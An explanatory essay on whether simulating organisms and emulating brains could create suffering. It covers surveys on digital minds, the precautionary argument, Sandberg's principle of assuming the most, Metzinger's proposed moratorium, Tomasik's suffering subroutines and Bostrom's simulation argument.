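Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasoning.

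The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system.

Caviola and Saad recruited mainly through research groups and networks already interested in the subject, and they warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. But the dates their respondents gave are not very different from those given by a broader group. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers with figures of 25% for conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. This agreement shows that the idea has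 support beyond a small circle of enthusiasts, but it isn't strong evidence that the idea is true, since none of these people can test a machine for experience.

The survey also leaves out most of the simulated organisms that anyone could build soon. Caviola and Saad asked participants to consider only minds with at least roughly the capacity for welfare of a typical human, to avoid disputes about huge populations of minds that each feel very little. A sentient simulation of a worm or fly would almost certainly fall below that threshold, and one of a mouse might too. The chance that someone creates a computer system with any feelings at all should therefore be at least as high as these figures.

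## The argument for refraining when feeling is uncertain

Nobody can yet show that a simulated mouse would feel pain, or that it wouldn't. The precautionary argument starts from this ignorance. For a single simulated animal, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The simulated animal might be sentient.
2. If it is, the research will probably hurt it.
3. Nobody can tell whether it is, either beforehand or during the experiment.
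4. If an action has a serious enough chance of seriously harming someone, people should hold back from it unless they have a very good justification.

Therefore, without such a justification, researchers should hold back.

Refraining could mean never running the simulation, or running it but doing nothing to the simulated animal that would be wrong to do to the living one. The premises more easily support the second option, because a simulated mouse sleeping in a warm virtual nest is not harmed even if it is sentient. To justify never running the simulation, you would have to show that nobody can build or run the mouse without hurting it.

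### How small a chance counts

It is easy to claim that a program might be sentient. Caviola and Saad found that their respondents cited little evidence that sentient software is impossible in principle. But nobody can prove that a spreadsheet feels nothing either, so if any chance of sentience were enough, the argument for refraining would rule out almost every program.

The argument therefore needs a minimum probability of feeling. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, a paper about how people might mistreat sentient software while making it safe, Bradley and Saad (2025) require a "non-negligible" probability that a system has interests of its own. This excludes the spreadsheet, because the only reason to think it might feel is that nobody has proved it doesn't. They don't give a number below which a probability is negligible.

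The Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg, who used to simulate neural networks for a living, has a rougher way of finding the limit, which is to compare a program with living things whose possible feelings people already ignore. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls switching off his office computer one evening, realising that he had just deleted a neural network, and wondering whether he had killed something. He then reflected that the network was simpler than the chemical networks inside the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor. Similarly, someone who swats flies without a thought has little reason to object to a crude model of a fly's brain, although the comparison might instead persuade them to stop swatting flies.

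Emulations of mammals are well above any sensible limit. For a human brain emulation, Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance of consciousness and moral interests at 50% or more. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that its interests are comparable to an ordinary human's. A convinced supporter of integrated information theory would dispute the 1%, but most people are not that sure of any theory of consciousness. The figure for a mouse emulation should be only slightly lower, since there is little doubt that living mice feel pain.

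Some critics think people shouldn't base decisions on small probabilities, but 1% is not tiny. Bradley and Saad point out that it is far above the risks people let airlines and drinks companies impose on customers. The critics' objection is reasonable when the probability is much smaller. Suppose someone claims that a program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing a trillion trillion minds in agony. That gives a trillion expected victims, which would make the program the worst problem on Earth. It's reasonable to ignore this kind of arithmetic, partly because anyone can win the argument by inventing a bigger number.

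The comparison with airlines isn't perfect, because passengers can certainly be hurt, whereas we don't know whether a simulated organism can feel anything. A demolition crew might be a better comparison. If the crew thought there was a 1% chance that someone was asleep in the building, they would be wrong to demolish it, even if it later turned out to be empty. But this is partly because waiting would do little harm. If the building were about to collapse onto a school, they might be right to go ahead.

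The probability that justifies restraint depends on what would be lost by refraining. *The stakes of AI moral status*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that treating AI systems as if they mattered when they don't can also have serious downsides. *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki, 2020) discusses surrogates for living human brains and relates the question of their moral status to the problem of inductive risk, which is that the evidence you should demand before acting on a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People who favour precaution usually think about the harm of wrongly denying that something feels, but wrongly assuming that it feels would also do harm if it delayed a treatment for a terrible disease.

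### Assuming the most

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) credits Sandberg with pioneering the ethics of brain emulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) argues that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain because philosophers disagree about the status of living animals and nobody knows whether software can feel.

On the first problem, Sandberg considers theories on which animals matter only indirectly. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes his summary of these theories, which hold that animals don't merit moral consideration themselves and that our duties towards them are really duties towards humanity. Cruelty to a dog might be wrong, for instance, because it makes people crueller to one another. Sandberg's paper extends this to software, arguing that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel,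 the same cruel impulse is present when someone pinches an emulated mouse's tail. This would give researchers a reason for restraint even if the emulation felt nothing. It's a weak reason, though, because the impulse depends on what the researcher believes, and someone who is sure that the tail is only numbers is not being cruel in the same way.

Sandberg's answer to the second problem is the principle of assuming the most, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* Researchers should assume that an emulation may have every mental property of the animal it copies, and should give it the treatment due to that animal. The assumption holds "absent countervailing evidence", according to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. Asked what such evidence would be, Sandberg gave as his simplest case a simulation whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like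 the real animal's. He said that activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that nobody is conscious, but that a simulation showing it would already be close enough to a brain to be worrying.

This partly undermines the premise that nobody can tell whether a simulation feels anything. Researchers can sometimes tell that a simulation is a poor candidate for sentience, but they can't confirm that a good candidate feels something. Sandberg told Live Science that "we have to build these systems" and that settling the matter may require emulating a human and asking the emulation whether it is conscious and in pain.

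It is unclear how much we could learn from an emulation's answer about whether it feels anything, since under integrated information theory it could complain of pain without feeling any. But if an emulation sincerely reported feeling nothing, that would be surprising, and it would be useful evidence against functionalism.

Sandberg doesn't want a ban, partly because he thinks building emulations can teach us something. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg describes brain emulation as a way to test its own philosophical assumptions, including functionalism. He also thinks researchers could avoid much of the suffering, for example with virtual painkillers, and that emulations could spare living laboratory animals. When he spoke to Ars Technica, no existing simulation worried him, though he expected that to change within a few years.

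### A painful experiment on a virtual mouse

Suppose a laboratory has an emulated mouse and wants to know how the brain's pain circuits change after a nerve injury. The plan is to cut a nerve in the mouse's virtual hind leg and record its brain for four simulated weeks. Under Sandberg's principle, the decision might go like this:

1. The team looks for evidence against sentience by comparing the emulation's activity with recordings from living mice. If the two look nothing alike, the team can treat the emulation as ordinary software. Say they match well.
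2. The team then has to assume that the injury will hurt as much as it would hurt a living mouse.
3. An ethics committee asks its usual questions. Is the answer worth four weeks of pain? Would a milder injury or a shorter recording do? Painkillers are no help here, because the pain is what the team wants to study.
4. If the committee would refuse the experiment on a living mouse, it refuses this one. If it would allow the experiment but end it when the animal reached a certain level of distress, it sets the same limit for the emulation.

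Sandberg likewise argued in a talk, summarised in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), that an experiment too painful to perform on a biological animal may also be too painful to perform on its emulation.

Sandberg's principle permits a lot in practice. Committees approve painful experiments on living mice, so they would approve some on emulated mice. As Ars Technica notes, even the strictest laboratory standards put few limits on what researchers do to invertebrates, so a perfect emulation of a fly would get almost no protection. If laboratories already treat animals badly, the principle would let them treat emulations just as badly.

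Sandberg's principle also ignores how likely the emulation is to feel anything. Suppose the laboratory could run the nerve experiment on a living mouse, which it is 95% sure can feel pain, or on an emulation that it thinks has a 5% chance of feeling pain. Under the principle, the two experiments are equally bad, although the expected pain is 19 times greater for the living mouse. That makes the principle a poor guide to which experiment to run. It works better as a rule for looking after an emulation that a team has already decided to run, because nobody has to argue about whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

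This argument is harder to apply to a partial simulation. The Allen Institute's simulated cortex doesn't correspond to any animal that has ever lived. The closest match would be a cortex cut out of a mouse and kept alive, and it's hard to say what treating that decently would involve.

### Faulty brains on the way to good ones

The laboratory in this example has an emulation that works. To get it, someone had to build many that didn't.

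Developers have to guess the values that a connectome leaves out, run the model, compare it with the animal and adjust. Shiu and colleagues had to set only one value this way for the fly, but a mouse emulation would have many. Even five values, with ten plausible settings each, would give 100,000 combinations. Running each combination for one simulated minute would add up to 69 days of brain time, nearly all of it in brains that don't work properly. A team would probably search more efficiently than this, but it would still run many failed emulations. Koene (2025), in a draft paper from the brain-emulation group Carboncopies, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems.

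Some of those failures might suffer. Metzinger objected to conscious software on these grounds long before anyone had a whole fly connectome. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional disabilities in order to study how they develop. No decent ethics committee would agree. But he argues that the first conscious machines could be very like those infants, because they would feel their defects and have nobody on the committee to represent them.

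A damaged emulation may also be unable to show that anything is wrong. A mouse in pain squeals because signals travel from its pain circuits to its motor neurons and on to its muscles. In a half-built emulation, any of these links could be missing. The pain circuits could be firing constantly while the virtual body sits still, and a developer would see a calm mouse. Developers may unintentionally make this worse if they keep adjusting the model until it looks healthy. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that companies have more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. As Chomanski explains, researchers can't stop suffering they can't detect, however bad it is.

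On the other hand, consciousness seems easy to disrupt. An anaesthetic can remove it while leaving most of the brain's wiring intact, so a badly broken emulation might feel nothing. Sandberg's principle also counts activity unlike a real animal's as evidence against sentience. The earliest failures are therefore probably harmless. The greater worry is later emulations that work well enough to feel but not well enough to avoid suffering. Most of the risk would come shortly before success, when a team would least want to stop.

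Researchers would also have to decide what to do with failed emulations. Sandberg's principle would have them treat a damaged mouse emulation as an injured mouse, and laboratories routinely euthanize injured mice. But Sandberg argues, in the passage quoted by BioEdge, that it would be wrong to switch off a human emulation if it would be wrong to switch off life support for a person in the same condition. Laboratories could end up caring indefinitely for many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources, have no realistic prospect of a cure and do nothing to improve the technology. Pausing them might help, but Sandberg isn't sure whether it would be right to keep them in storage while researchers try to make a better version.

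The strongest reason to refrain altogether is the need for debugging, since a team can't promise to treat an emulated mouse well before it knows how to make a healthy one. But this is a much stronger reason against developing emulations than against using them. Once a team has a healthy emulated mouse, any harm from debugging has already happened, and refusing to use the mouse would not undo it.

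### Emma

Bradley and Saad describe what development might be like for a human emulation. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of them all. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles a dream or a psychosis. After another million or so years of trial and error, she can think clearly, and the company begins to shape her goals so that she will be safe and useful, a process called alignment. Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit, though they stress that it is not a forecast.

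The most obvious concern is suffering. OpenMind makes Emma anxious or frightened whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. Causing suffering isn't always wrong, as with a painful operation that saves the patient, but nearly all of Emma's suffering is avoidable and hardly any of it is for her benefit.

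The company also deletes many copies of Emma when tests go badly. It can't claim self-defence, because the early copies are too confused to threaten anyone, and because it chose to create something it knew could become dangerous. It constantly deceives Emma as well. To find out how she would behave if free, it makes her believe she has escaped into the real world, then erases her memory if she does the wrong thing.

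The other wrongs are creating her while foreseeing all this, brainwashing her, watching her without her consent, exploiting her labour, confining her, holding back her abilities, and denying her any political say. OpenMind would have to avoid or justify all ten. It would also have to show that it had not missed any others, including harms that humans can't imagine because no human mind has ever been in such states.

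Much of this list is about selling Emma as a worker, which a neuroscience laboratory would have no need to do. But it might still deceive, confine and delete a human emulation in the course of ordinary experiments. Most of the list doesn't apply to a mouse, which has no political interests and no beliefs about laboratories to manipulate. People disagree about whether killing a mouse painlessly wrongs it, and laboratories already cage mice. The main remaining concerns are suffering, the decision to create an animal that will probably suffer, and the possibility of unfamiliar harms.

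If suffering is the only serious wrong that can be done to a mouse, a laboratory that could reliably prevent it would have answered most of the case against emulating mice, but not the case against emulating people, because someone can wrong a person without causing any pain.

Bradley and Saad also find that fixing one wrong tends to cause another. Saving a backup of Emma before each test means that nobody is lost for good, but it creates more Emmas, and someone has to decide what happens to them all. Disabling her pain centre would probably impair her in other ways. Asking for her consent doesn't work either, since she can't consent to the process that makes her capable of consenting. They think there is a strong presumption against development, though they don't conclude that it can't be done ethically, and that developers should wait until they have solved these problems. In their view,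 even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like ours would require a justification.

### A being that would not otherwise exist

OpenMind could reply that Emma has nothing to complain about. If her life is good on the whole, and the only realistic alternative was never to create her, nobody is worse off. A laboratory could say the same of an emulated mouse, which exists only because someone wanted to experiment on it.

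This defence fails for many of the simulations that people worry about. If a laboratory runs a simulated mouse for ten minutes of pain and then deletes it, the mouse's life is not good on the whole. A laboratory could add enough pleasant hours to make up for the painful ones, but Bradley and Saad doubt that many would. Farmers could give every cow a happy life before slaughter, but they mostly don't, because shoppers prefer cheaper meat. A benefit also doesn't usually cancel a wrong. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who punches a colleague and defends it by pointing out that he once supported a large pay rise for her. And pleasure given to a later, healthy emulation doesn't compensate the broken ones that came before it.

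The defence also confuses creating someone with what happens to them afterwards. Parents can't excuse hitting a child by saying that the child would not otherwise exist, because they could have had the child without hitting it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, think that creators owe more to the beings they make than to strangers. Someone who runs a simulated world can cause disasters in it, resurrect its dead and rewrite its inhabitants' personalities. Chomanski quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza as saying that a person with the powers of a god also has a god's obligations.

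Chomanski tests this with a story in which a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. In return, a man named Balthasar will have secret control over a device in the child's brain that can alter its personality or kill it instantly. If everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, Chomanski thinks it is permissible to accept. If everyone there is selfish and enjoys cruelty, accepting would plainly be wrong, even though refusing means that the child never exists. So whether you may create someone this helpless depends on how you can expect people to treat them.

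The defence is more convincing when the harm is inseparable from the creation. Suppose a scanning error gives an emulated mouse mild, permanent pain, but its life is still worth living. Correcting the scan would have produced a different mouse, so nobody could have made this one better off. If an act can be wrong only when it leaves someone worse off, creating this mouse was not wrong. Bradley and Saad reject that assumption because they think taking an undue risk can be wrong even if it harms nobody. Most people would also blame a laboratory that could have made a healthy mouse and knowingly made one in pain. But this disagreement is about ethics in general, and would remain even if everyone agreed that the emulated mouse could feel.

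## What scale adds: copies, repeated runs and simulated ecosystems

A laboratory with an emulated mouse can make another by copying a file instead of breeding an animal. It can run the copies side by side, run them faster than real time, or return a mouse to an earlier state and start again. A researcher could take a painful experiment that an ethics committee would allow on one mouse and run it a million times by changing a number in a script.

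### One painful minute

Suppose a procedure causes one minute of pain. The total is easy to work out:

total pain = copies × runs per copy × minutes of pain per run

If the laboratory makes 1,000 copies and runs each of them 1,000 times, the total is a million simulated minutes, or about 1.9 years. If the program runs 100 times faster than real time, each simulated minute takes 0.6 seconds, and the batch finishes in ten minutes if all the copies run at once. A faster run contains as much pain as a slower one, since the simulated brain goes through the same steps, so more pain could occur before anyone looks at the results.

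Modellers already repeat simulations many times. The 48,000 one-second runs that Shiu and colleagues used to study feeding add up to 13 hours of fly-brain time. If emulating a mouse takes 20 graphics processors, as Schons estimates, a data centre with 20,000 of them could run 1,000 mice at once. In real time, those mice would together accumulate nearly three years of experience every day. Large research universities keep more than 1,000 living mice, so for now emulated mice would add to the number of laboratory animals but not dwarf it.

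The sum counts every run separately. If exact repetition adds nothing, which is one answer to the puzzle about duplicate runs, a million identical runs contain only one minute of pain, though a million runs with different random inputs still contain a million minutes. The sum also combines the pain of separate mice, so no single mouse suffers for two years. Each run starts afresh, so no mouse dreads the next minute or is worn down by the last one. You could reasonably think that two unbroken years of pain would be worse than a million separate minutes, and still think that a million minutes are much worse than one.

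Even the minute is a unit chosen for convenience. A science of suffering needs to identify the smallest episode of suffering that can be counted, which Metzinger calls the metric problem. He proposes a single moment in which something bad becomes part of a system's conscious model of itself and seems simply real. He would begin by counting how often such moments occur, though he accepts that their intensity matters too. Nobody knows how to count them in a living mouse, let alone an emulated one.

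Copying also links the risk of pain across runs. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that its emulation feels pain. The expected total for the million runs is then 5% of 1.9 years, or about 35 days. But the copies all run the same program on the same kind of machine, so almost certainly either all of them feel pain or none do, rather than one in 20. A laboratory that used 1,000 different species of doubtful sentience would probably be right about some and wrong about others, whereas a mistake about one copy would almost certainly apply to all million.

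### Metzinger's second explosion

Metzinger argues that evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering. Pain and frustration were so effective at driving animals to learn and avoid harm that natural selection filled the world with creatures that could suffer, long before people existed. He fears that artificial systems could cause a second explosion. Conscious machines might come to outnumber humans, and even those of low intelligence could suffer intensely.

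Metzinger argues that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without very good reasons. He warns that a second explosion of suffering could be enormous and impossible to undo. Nobody can calculate how likely it is, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware. He thinks it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this size, so he calls for a global ban, until 2050, on all research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness.

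The date is provisional. Metzinger also wants funding for research into artificial suffering, and its results could end the ban early, extend it, or narrow it to particular kinds of experience. He concedes that this research might itself produce the first artificial suffering, and that there might still be no conscious machines many centuries from now.

Metzinger wrote mainly about artificial intelligence, so applying his wording to simulated organisms takes some interpretation. The ban clearly covers a project that sets out to upload a conscious person. It very probably also covers a team that emulates a mouse to study epilepsy. The team has no interest in making the mouse conscious, but it would be knowingly risking that, because it knows that many philosophers think a faithful emulation would be conscious.

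The case of the fly is less clear, because Metzinger doesn't say how small a chance counts as a risk. His red line may help, since he thinks nobody should deliberately create an artificial self, however rudimentary. Today's fly models seem to lack even a rudimentary self, so they are probably permitted. Mapping connectomes and recording from living brains creates no artificial consciousness, though a mapping project that exists only to make an emulation possible could fall under the word "indirectly".

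The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem, because a researcher who is certain that programs can't feel anything doesn't knowingly risk creating consciousness. Taken literally, the ban would stop only the researchers who worry about suffering. A rule based on it would have to use some outside test instead of the researcher's beliefs, such as the size of the brain or which regions and bodily states the model includes.

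### Is the moratorium a category error?

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, argues that Metzinger's case rests on a category error, which means attributing to something a property that only a different sort of thing can have, as in "the number two is blue." Krzanowski thinks Metzinger assumes that any conscious system, whatever its origin and material, would have the capacities of a living one, including the capacity to suffer. In his view, Metzinger then moves from imaginary machines to real ones and demands worldwide action about them.

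This misreads Metzinger, whose argument requires only that some artificial systems might suffer. He doesn't claim that every conscious system does. He lists necessary conditions for suffering because he thinks some conscious systems could lack them, and he describes designs that might lack them.

Reasoning about things that don't exist yet is also legitimate. Engineers work out whether a bridge would collapse while it is still a drawing, and they don't confuse the drawing with the bridge. "The machine is in pain" is a category error like "the number two is blue" only if machines are the kind of thing that can't feel. Some philosophers believe they are, but functionalists disagree, and calling the sentence a category error doesn't settle who is right.

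Krzanowski quotes the engineer Igor Aleksander, who argues that living things acquire particular drives and needs as they become conscious, and that designed machines do not. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot built from scratch would suffer as animals do, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an emulated mouse would, because emulating a mouse includes copying its drives.

Krzanowski raises a better objection. He admits there is "some truth" in the reply that it is safer to assume machines can suffer, but points out that similar ignorance surrounds all advanced AI research, and says nobody calls for a halt to that. A widely signed open letter had already called for one in 2023, but his demand for consistency is still reasonable. Almost any new technology carries some risk that nobody can calculate. If that were enough for a ban, very little research would survive, so Metzinger needs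 a positive reason to think that this risk is more than a bare possibility. There is such a reason for an emulated mammal, which would copy the workings of an animal that almost certainly feels, but hardly any for today's fly models.

Krzanowski concludes that ignorance should lead to careful research rather than a ban. Metzinger also wants research, so in practice they disagree about whether researchers can do enough of it without building the systems in question.

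### Suffering that nobody set out to simulate

Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, worries about two ways future computers might contain huge amounts of pain. He calls them sentient simulations, which are models of organisms accurate enough to be conscious, and suffering subroutines, which are processes that do some other job and happen to matter morally.

*A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make progress in physics. It splits the work among many "research teams", which compete for computing power by producing good results. Each team might be enough like an agent to be frustrated when it fails, even though nobody has modelled an animal, so a ban on brain emulation wouldn't prevent this. Metzinger also warns that companies will have a reason to build in a source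 of distress that a system can't switch off if it makes the system learn faster.

Tomasik suggests that designers could reward a system's success with pleasure instead of with relief from discomfort. However, *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), a chapter that discusses Metzinger's moratorium, doubts that anything could serve the function of pain without causing suffering. Carl Shulman, who introduced Tomasik to the idea that subroutines could matter morally, responded to the dialogue by pointing out that there can be happy subroutines too.

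Tomasik's notion of suffering is very broad. He thinks Metzinger's conditions exclude too much and is willing to treat any information that produces avoidance as a kind of negative valence. On that definition, the neurons that suppress feeding in the fly model would qualify. He accepts that fixed reflexes and even colliding particles show the same pattern, and says that what matters is the degree. He also has no settled way to count minds inside other minds, such as agents within teams within a larger system.

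Tomasik may be right that our idea of suffering is too narrow, but his broader one is hard to use. If nearly everything counts a little, the total depends on how much weight each thing gets, and nobody can measure the weights. A laboratory therefore can't use his idea to decide whether to run a fly model.

### A simulated pond

Tomasik's concern applies directly to simulated nature. He imagines scientists with enormous computing power running evolution over and over, to find out what kinds of life arise on different planets or to explore animals that might have existed. Such simulations would copy a harsh feature of nature. Tomasik (2015) points out in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* that many wild animals have tens or hundreds of young at a time, most of which die early and often painfully.

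A pair of frogs might produce 200 young over its lifetime. If the population is stable, an average of two survive to replace their parents, and the other 198 die before breeding. A simulated pond with 1,000 such pairs, run for 50 generations, would produce ten million young frogs, of which 9.9 million would die before breeding.

How much suffering this involves depends on when a frog begins to feel anything, if it ever does, and on how it dies. An egg eaten before it develops a nervous system hasn't suffered, but a tadpole that slowly starves might have. Tomasik infers that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Counting deaths gives every frog the same weight, even though the few survivors live far longer than the rest and may have many good days.

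A laboratory with one emulated mouse can feed it, give it virtual painkillers and stop the experiment if it is in distress. Someone simulating an ecosystem can't do the same for ten million frogs without ruining the simulation, because hunger, disease and predators keep the population in check, and evolution happens because some animals die while others breed. The researcher would also see only a graph of the population, not the individual frogs.

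Sandberg's principle of treating an emulated animal like the original is not much help with simulated ecosystems. Someone who makes a simulated pond, stocks it and decides how many fish to add is more like a zookeeper who puts 200 tadpoles into a tank with a pike than like someone walking past a wild pond. Few people think they have a duty to feed wild frogs, so the principle might seem to let the simulated ones starve, even though the simulator created their conditions.

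Fortunately, most questions about ecosystems don't require simulating brains. An ecologist can predict the number of frogs from birth and death rates, or by simulating each frog as a dot that moves according to a few simple rules. A simulation of herons hunting frogs needs frogs that jump away, but the frogs don't need to feel fear. The hard cases are studies of how nervous systems evolve, which might need vast numbers of detailed simulated brains and would need many of the simulated animals to die.

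### Simulated human histories

The largest simulations that philosophers discuss contain whole human civilisations. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom calls them ancestor-simulations because an advanced civilisation might run them to recreate its own past. He assumes that a program that copies a human brain in enough detail would be conscious.

Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people living 50 years each and gets 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all the thinking in human history. The correct product is about ten times larger. Even then, a computer the size of a planet, which might manage 10^42 operations a second, could run the whole of human history in at most about 15 millionths of a second.

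With that much power available, Bostrom asks what fraction of all people with experiences like ours are simulated. His formula is

*f* = (*p* × *i* × *N*) / (*p* × *i* × *N* + 1)

Here *p* is the share of civilisations like ours that survive to reach this stage, *i* is the share of those that are willing and able to run ancestor-simulations, and *N* is the average number each of those runs. If *p* and *i* are both 1% and *N* is a million, then *p* × *i* × *N* is 100, and *f* is 100/101, or about 99%. Since *N* could be far larger, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach this stage, almost none of those that do run such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

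Advanced civilisations might choose not to run ancestor-simulations for moral reasons, but the restraint would have to be nearly universal. With the numbers above, half of all people would be simulated if only one advanced civilisation in 10,000 ran them. Bostrom doubts that such a consensus is likely. A society would have to be able to enforce the ban as well as believe in it, and he says it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to regard the existence of our own as very valuable.

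You can be glad that humanity exists, though, without thinking it would be fine to put people through the Black Death again. Nobody designed the plague, but a simulator would have chosen to include it. Responding to the idea that we live in a simulation, Schwitzgebel writes that all the badness of such a world would seem to reflect its makers' "intentional cruelty or callous disregard". *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, a forum essay, considers the more lenient view that simulators only have to give their creatures more good than evil. If they must do this for each person, an accurate simulation of history is impossible to justify, because it would have to include babies who lived for a week in pain.

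In *Reality+*, David Chalmers considers more directly when it is permissible to create a simulated world. Astronomers don't need an ethics board to simulate lifeless galaxies, and Chalmers thinks simulating the evolution of plants raises few further problems. Simulating minds raises harder questions. If an intelligence agency tortures simulated humans to see how people react, that is horrific if the simulated humans are conscious, and perhaps acceptable if they aren't. Chalmers thinks a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious and would therefore matter as much as anyone else, so he thinks it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary person.

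Chalmers thinks people in a simulated world could be wronged even if they never suffered. He imagines a being that thinks, perceives and has goals but never feels pleasure or pain, and says it would be monstrous to kill it to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, a being can have moral status without sentience, and a laboratory can't solve every ethical problem by removing pain. He also rejects the suggestion that people in brief simulations count for less. He tests such ideas by asking whether we would accept them if we were the ones in the simulation.

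On Chalmers's view, a laboratory that runs 1,000 emulated copies of a person for a pleasant hour and then deletes them is accountable for what it did to 1,000 people, even though it caused no pain. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+*, he said that nobody should create conscious simulated beings indiscriminately and turn them off. But he thinks that if ants have only a minimal degree of consciousness, they may matter much less morally than humans.

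### From vast suffering to refraining now

Even if future simulations could contain enormous suffering, showing that researchers should hold back today requires further argument. That argument needs, among other things, a view about the value of happy lives. Metzinger explicitly gives preventing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that spreading into space would cause more suffering than it prevents, but he counts only suffering.

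Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could see large numbers as a reason to run simulations. If 1,000 emulated mice spend a day contentedly exploring a virtual meadow, that is 1,000 good days, and refusing to run them loses something. Many people take a middle view, that it is wrong to create miserable lives but nobody has a duty to create happy ones. On that view, adding mice makes a bad simulation worse but creates no obligation to run a good one. So numbers alone don't favour refraining. They make it more important to know what the animals would experience, especially since laboratories often want to study pain, fear and disease.

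Chalmers puts the chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible at 50% or more, and gives similar odds that someone will create many of them if they are. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, gives 10% to the first and is even more doubtful about the second, thinking it extremely unlikely that anyone would create them in huge numbers. A person who ignores very small chances could accept Godfrey-Smith's view and stop worrying about planet-sized computers. They would still have to worry about 1,000 emulated mice in a data centre, because once one such mouse exists, a laboratory could well copy it.

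It is harder to say whether today's work leads to either outcome. If Schons's forecasts are right, a moratorium until 2050 would cover the first emulations of both a mouse and a human. If the forecasts are 20 years too early, the moratorium might expire before either emulation was possible.

The best reason to act early, before there are millions of copies, is that an emulation of a mouse might cost a billion dollars to make and almost nothing to copy. Once the file is public, its makers can't control how often other people run it or what they do to the mouse. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* warns that people who design and use research simulations tend to underestimate how others could misuse them.

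But this is a reason to be careful about finishing and releasing an emulation of an animal that can probably feel. It is a much weaker reason to stop work on flies. Researchers will later use methods from fly models on mice, but better microscopes and faster chips will help them too, and no one proposes to ban those. Tomasik, who expects more future suffering than almost anyone else discussed here does, doesn't recommend trying to stop the technology either. He would rather make a deal with its supporters that lets them go ahead if they take stronger measures against suffering.

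## What would be lost by refraining

Most supporters of the technology that Tomasik worries about hope to understand brains and treat their diseases. Some hope simulated animals will replace living ones in laboratories, and a few think simulated lives could be worth creating for their own sake. How much would be lost by refraining depends on how realistic these hopes are, and on whether fulfilling them requires simulations that might feel something.

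### Understanding brains

A model of a fly's brain is useful mainly because it narrows the search for neurons involved in a behavior, since nobody could test every neuron one at a time. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, then stimulated the neurons that responded. This cut 127,400 candidates to 47 that, in the model, respond to sugar and can start feeding on their own. Earlier experiments on living flies had found ten types of neuron that do both. The model correctly identified all ten as responding to sugar and eight as able to start feeding.

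The model also reproduced a detail that the team had not tuned it for. A fly that tastes sugar on one side bends its proboscis towards that side. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar neurons on one side, the motor neuron on the opposite side fired more strongly, which is consistent with this bending.

Even one of the model's failures was useful. In living flies, a cell type called Usnea is important for feeding, but in the model it did almost nothing. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. When they suppressed a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

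These discoveries came from a simplified model that is a poor candidate for sentience. They could still have been made under a ban on emulating mammals, but not under a ban on simulating any whole brain.

An emulation would allow experiments that nobody can do on a living animal. Suppose you want to know whether a group of neurons stores a mouse's fear of a smell. You can silence the neurons and see whether the mouse still freezes, but the mouse learns from the test, so you can't repeat it on the same mouse in its original state. With an emulation, you could save its state, run the test with the neurons silenced, restore the saved state and run the test again with the neurons working. You could watch every neuron both times. Zanichelli and colleagues report that many scientists hope such models will show how perception, memory and decision-making arise from circuits. Schons also sees emulation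 as a way to find the computational solutions that evolution has produced, so that engineers can use them elsewhere.

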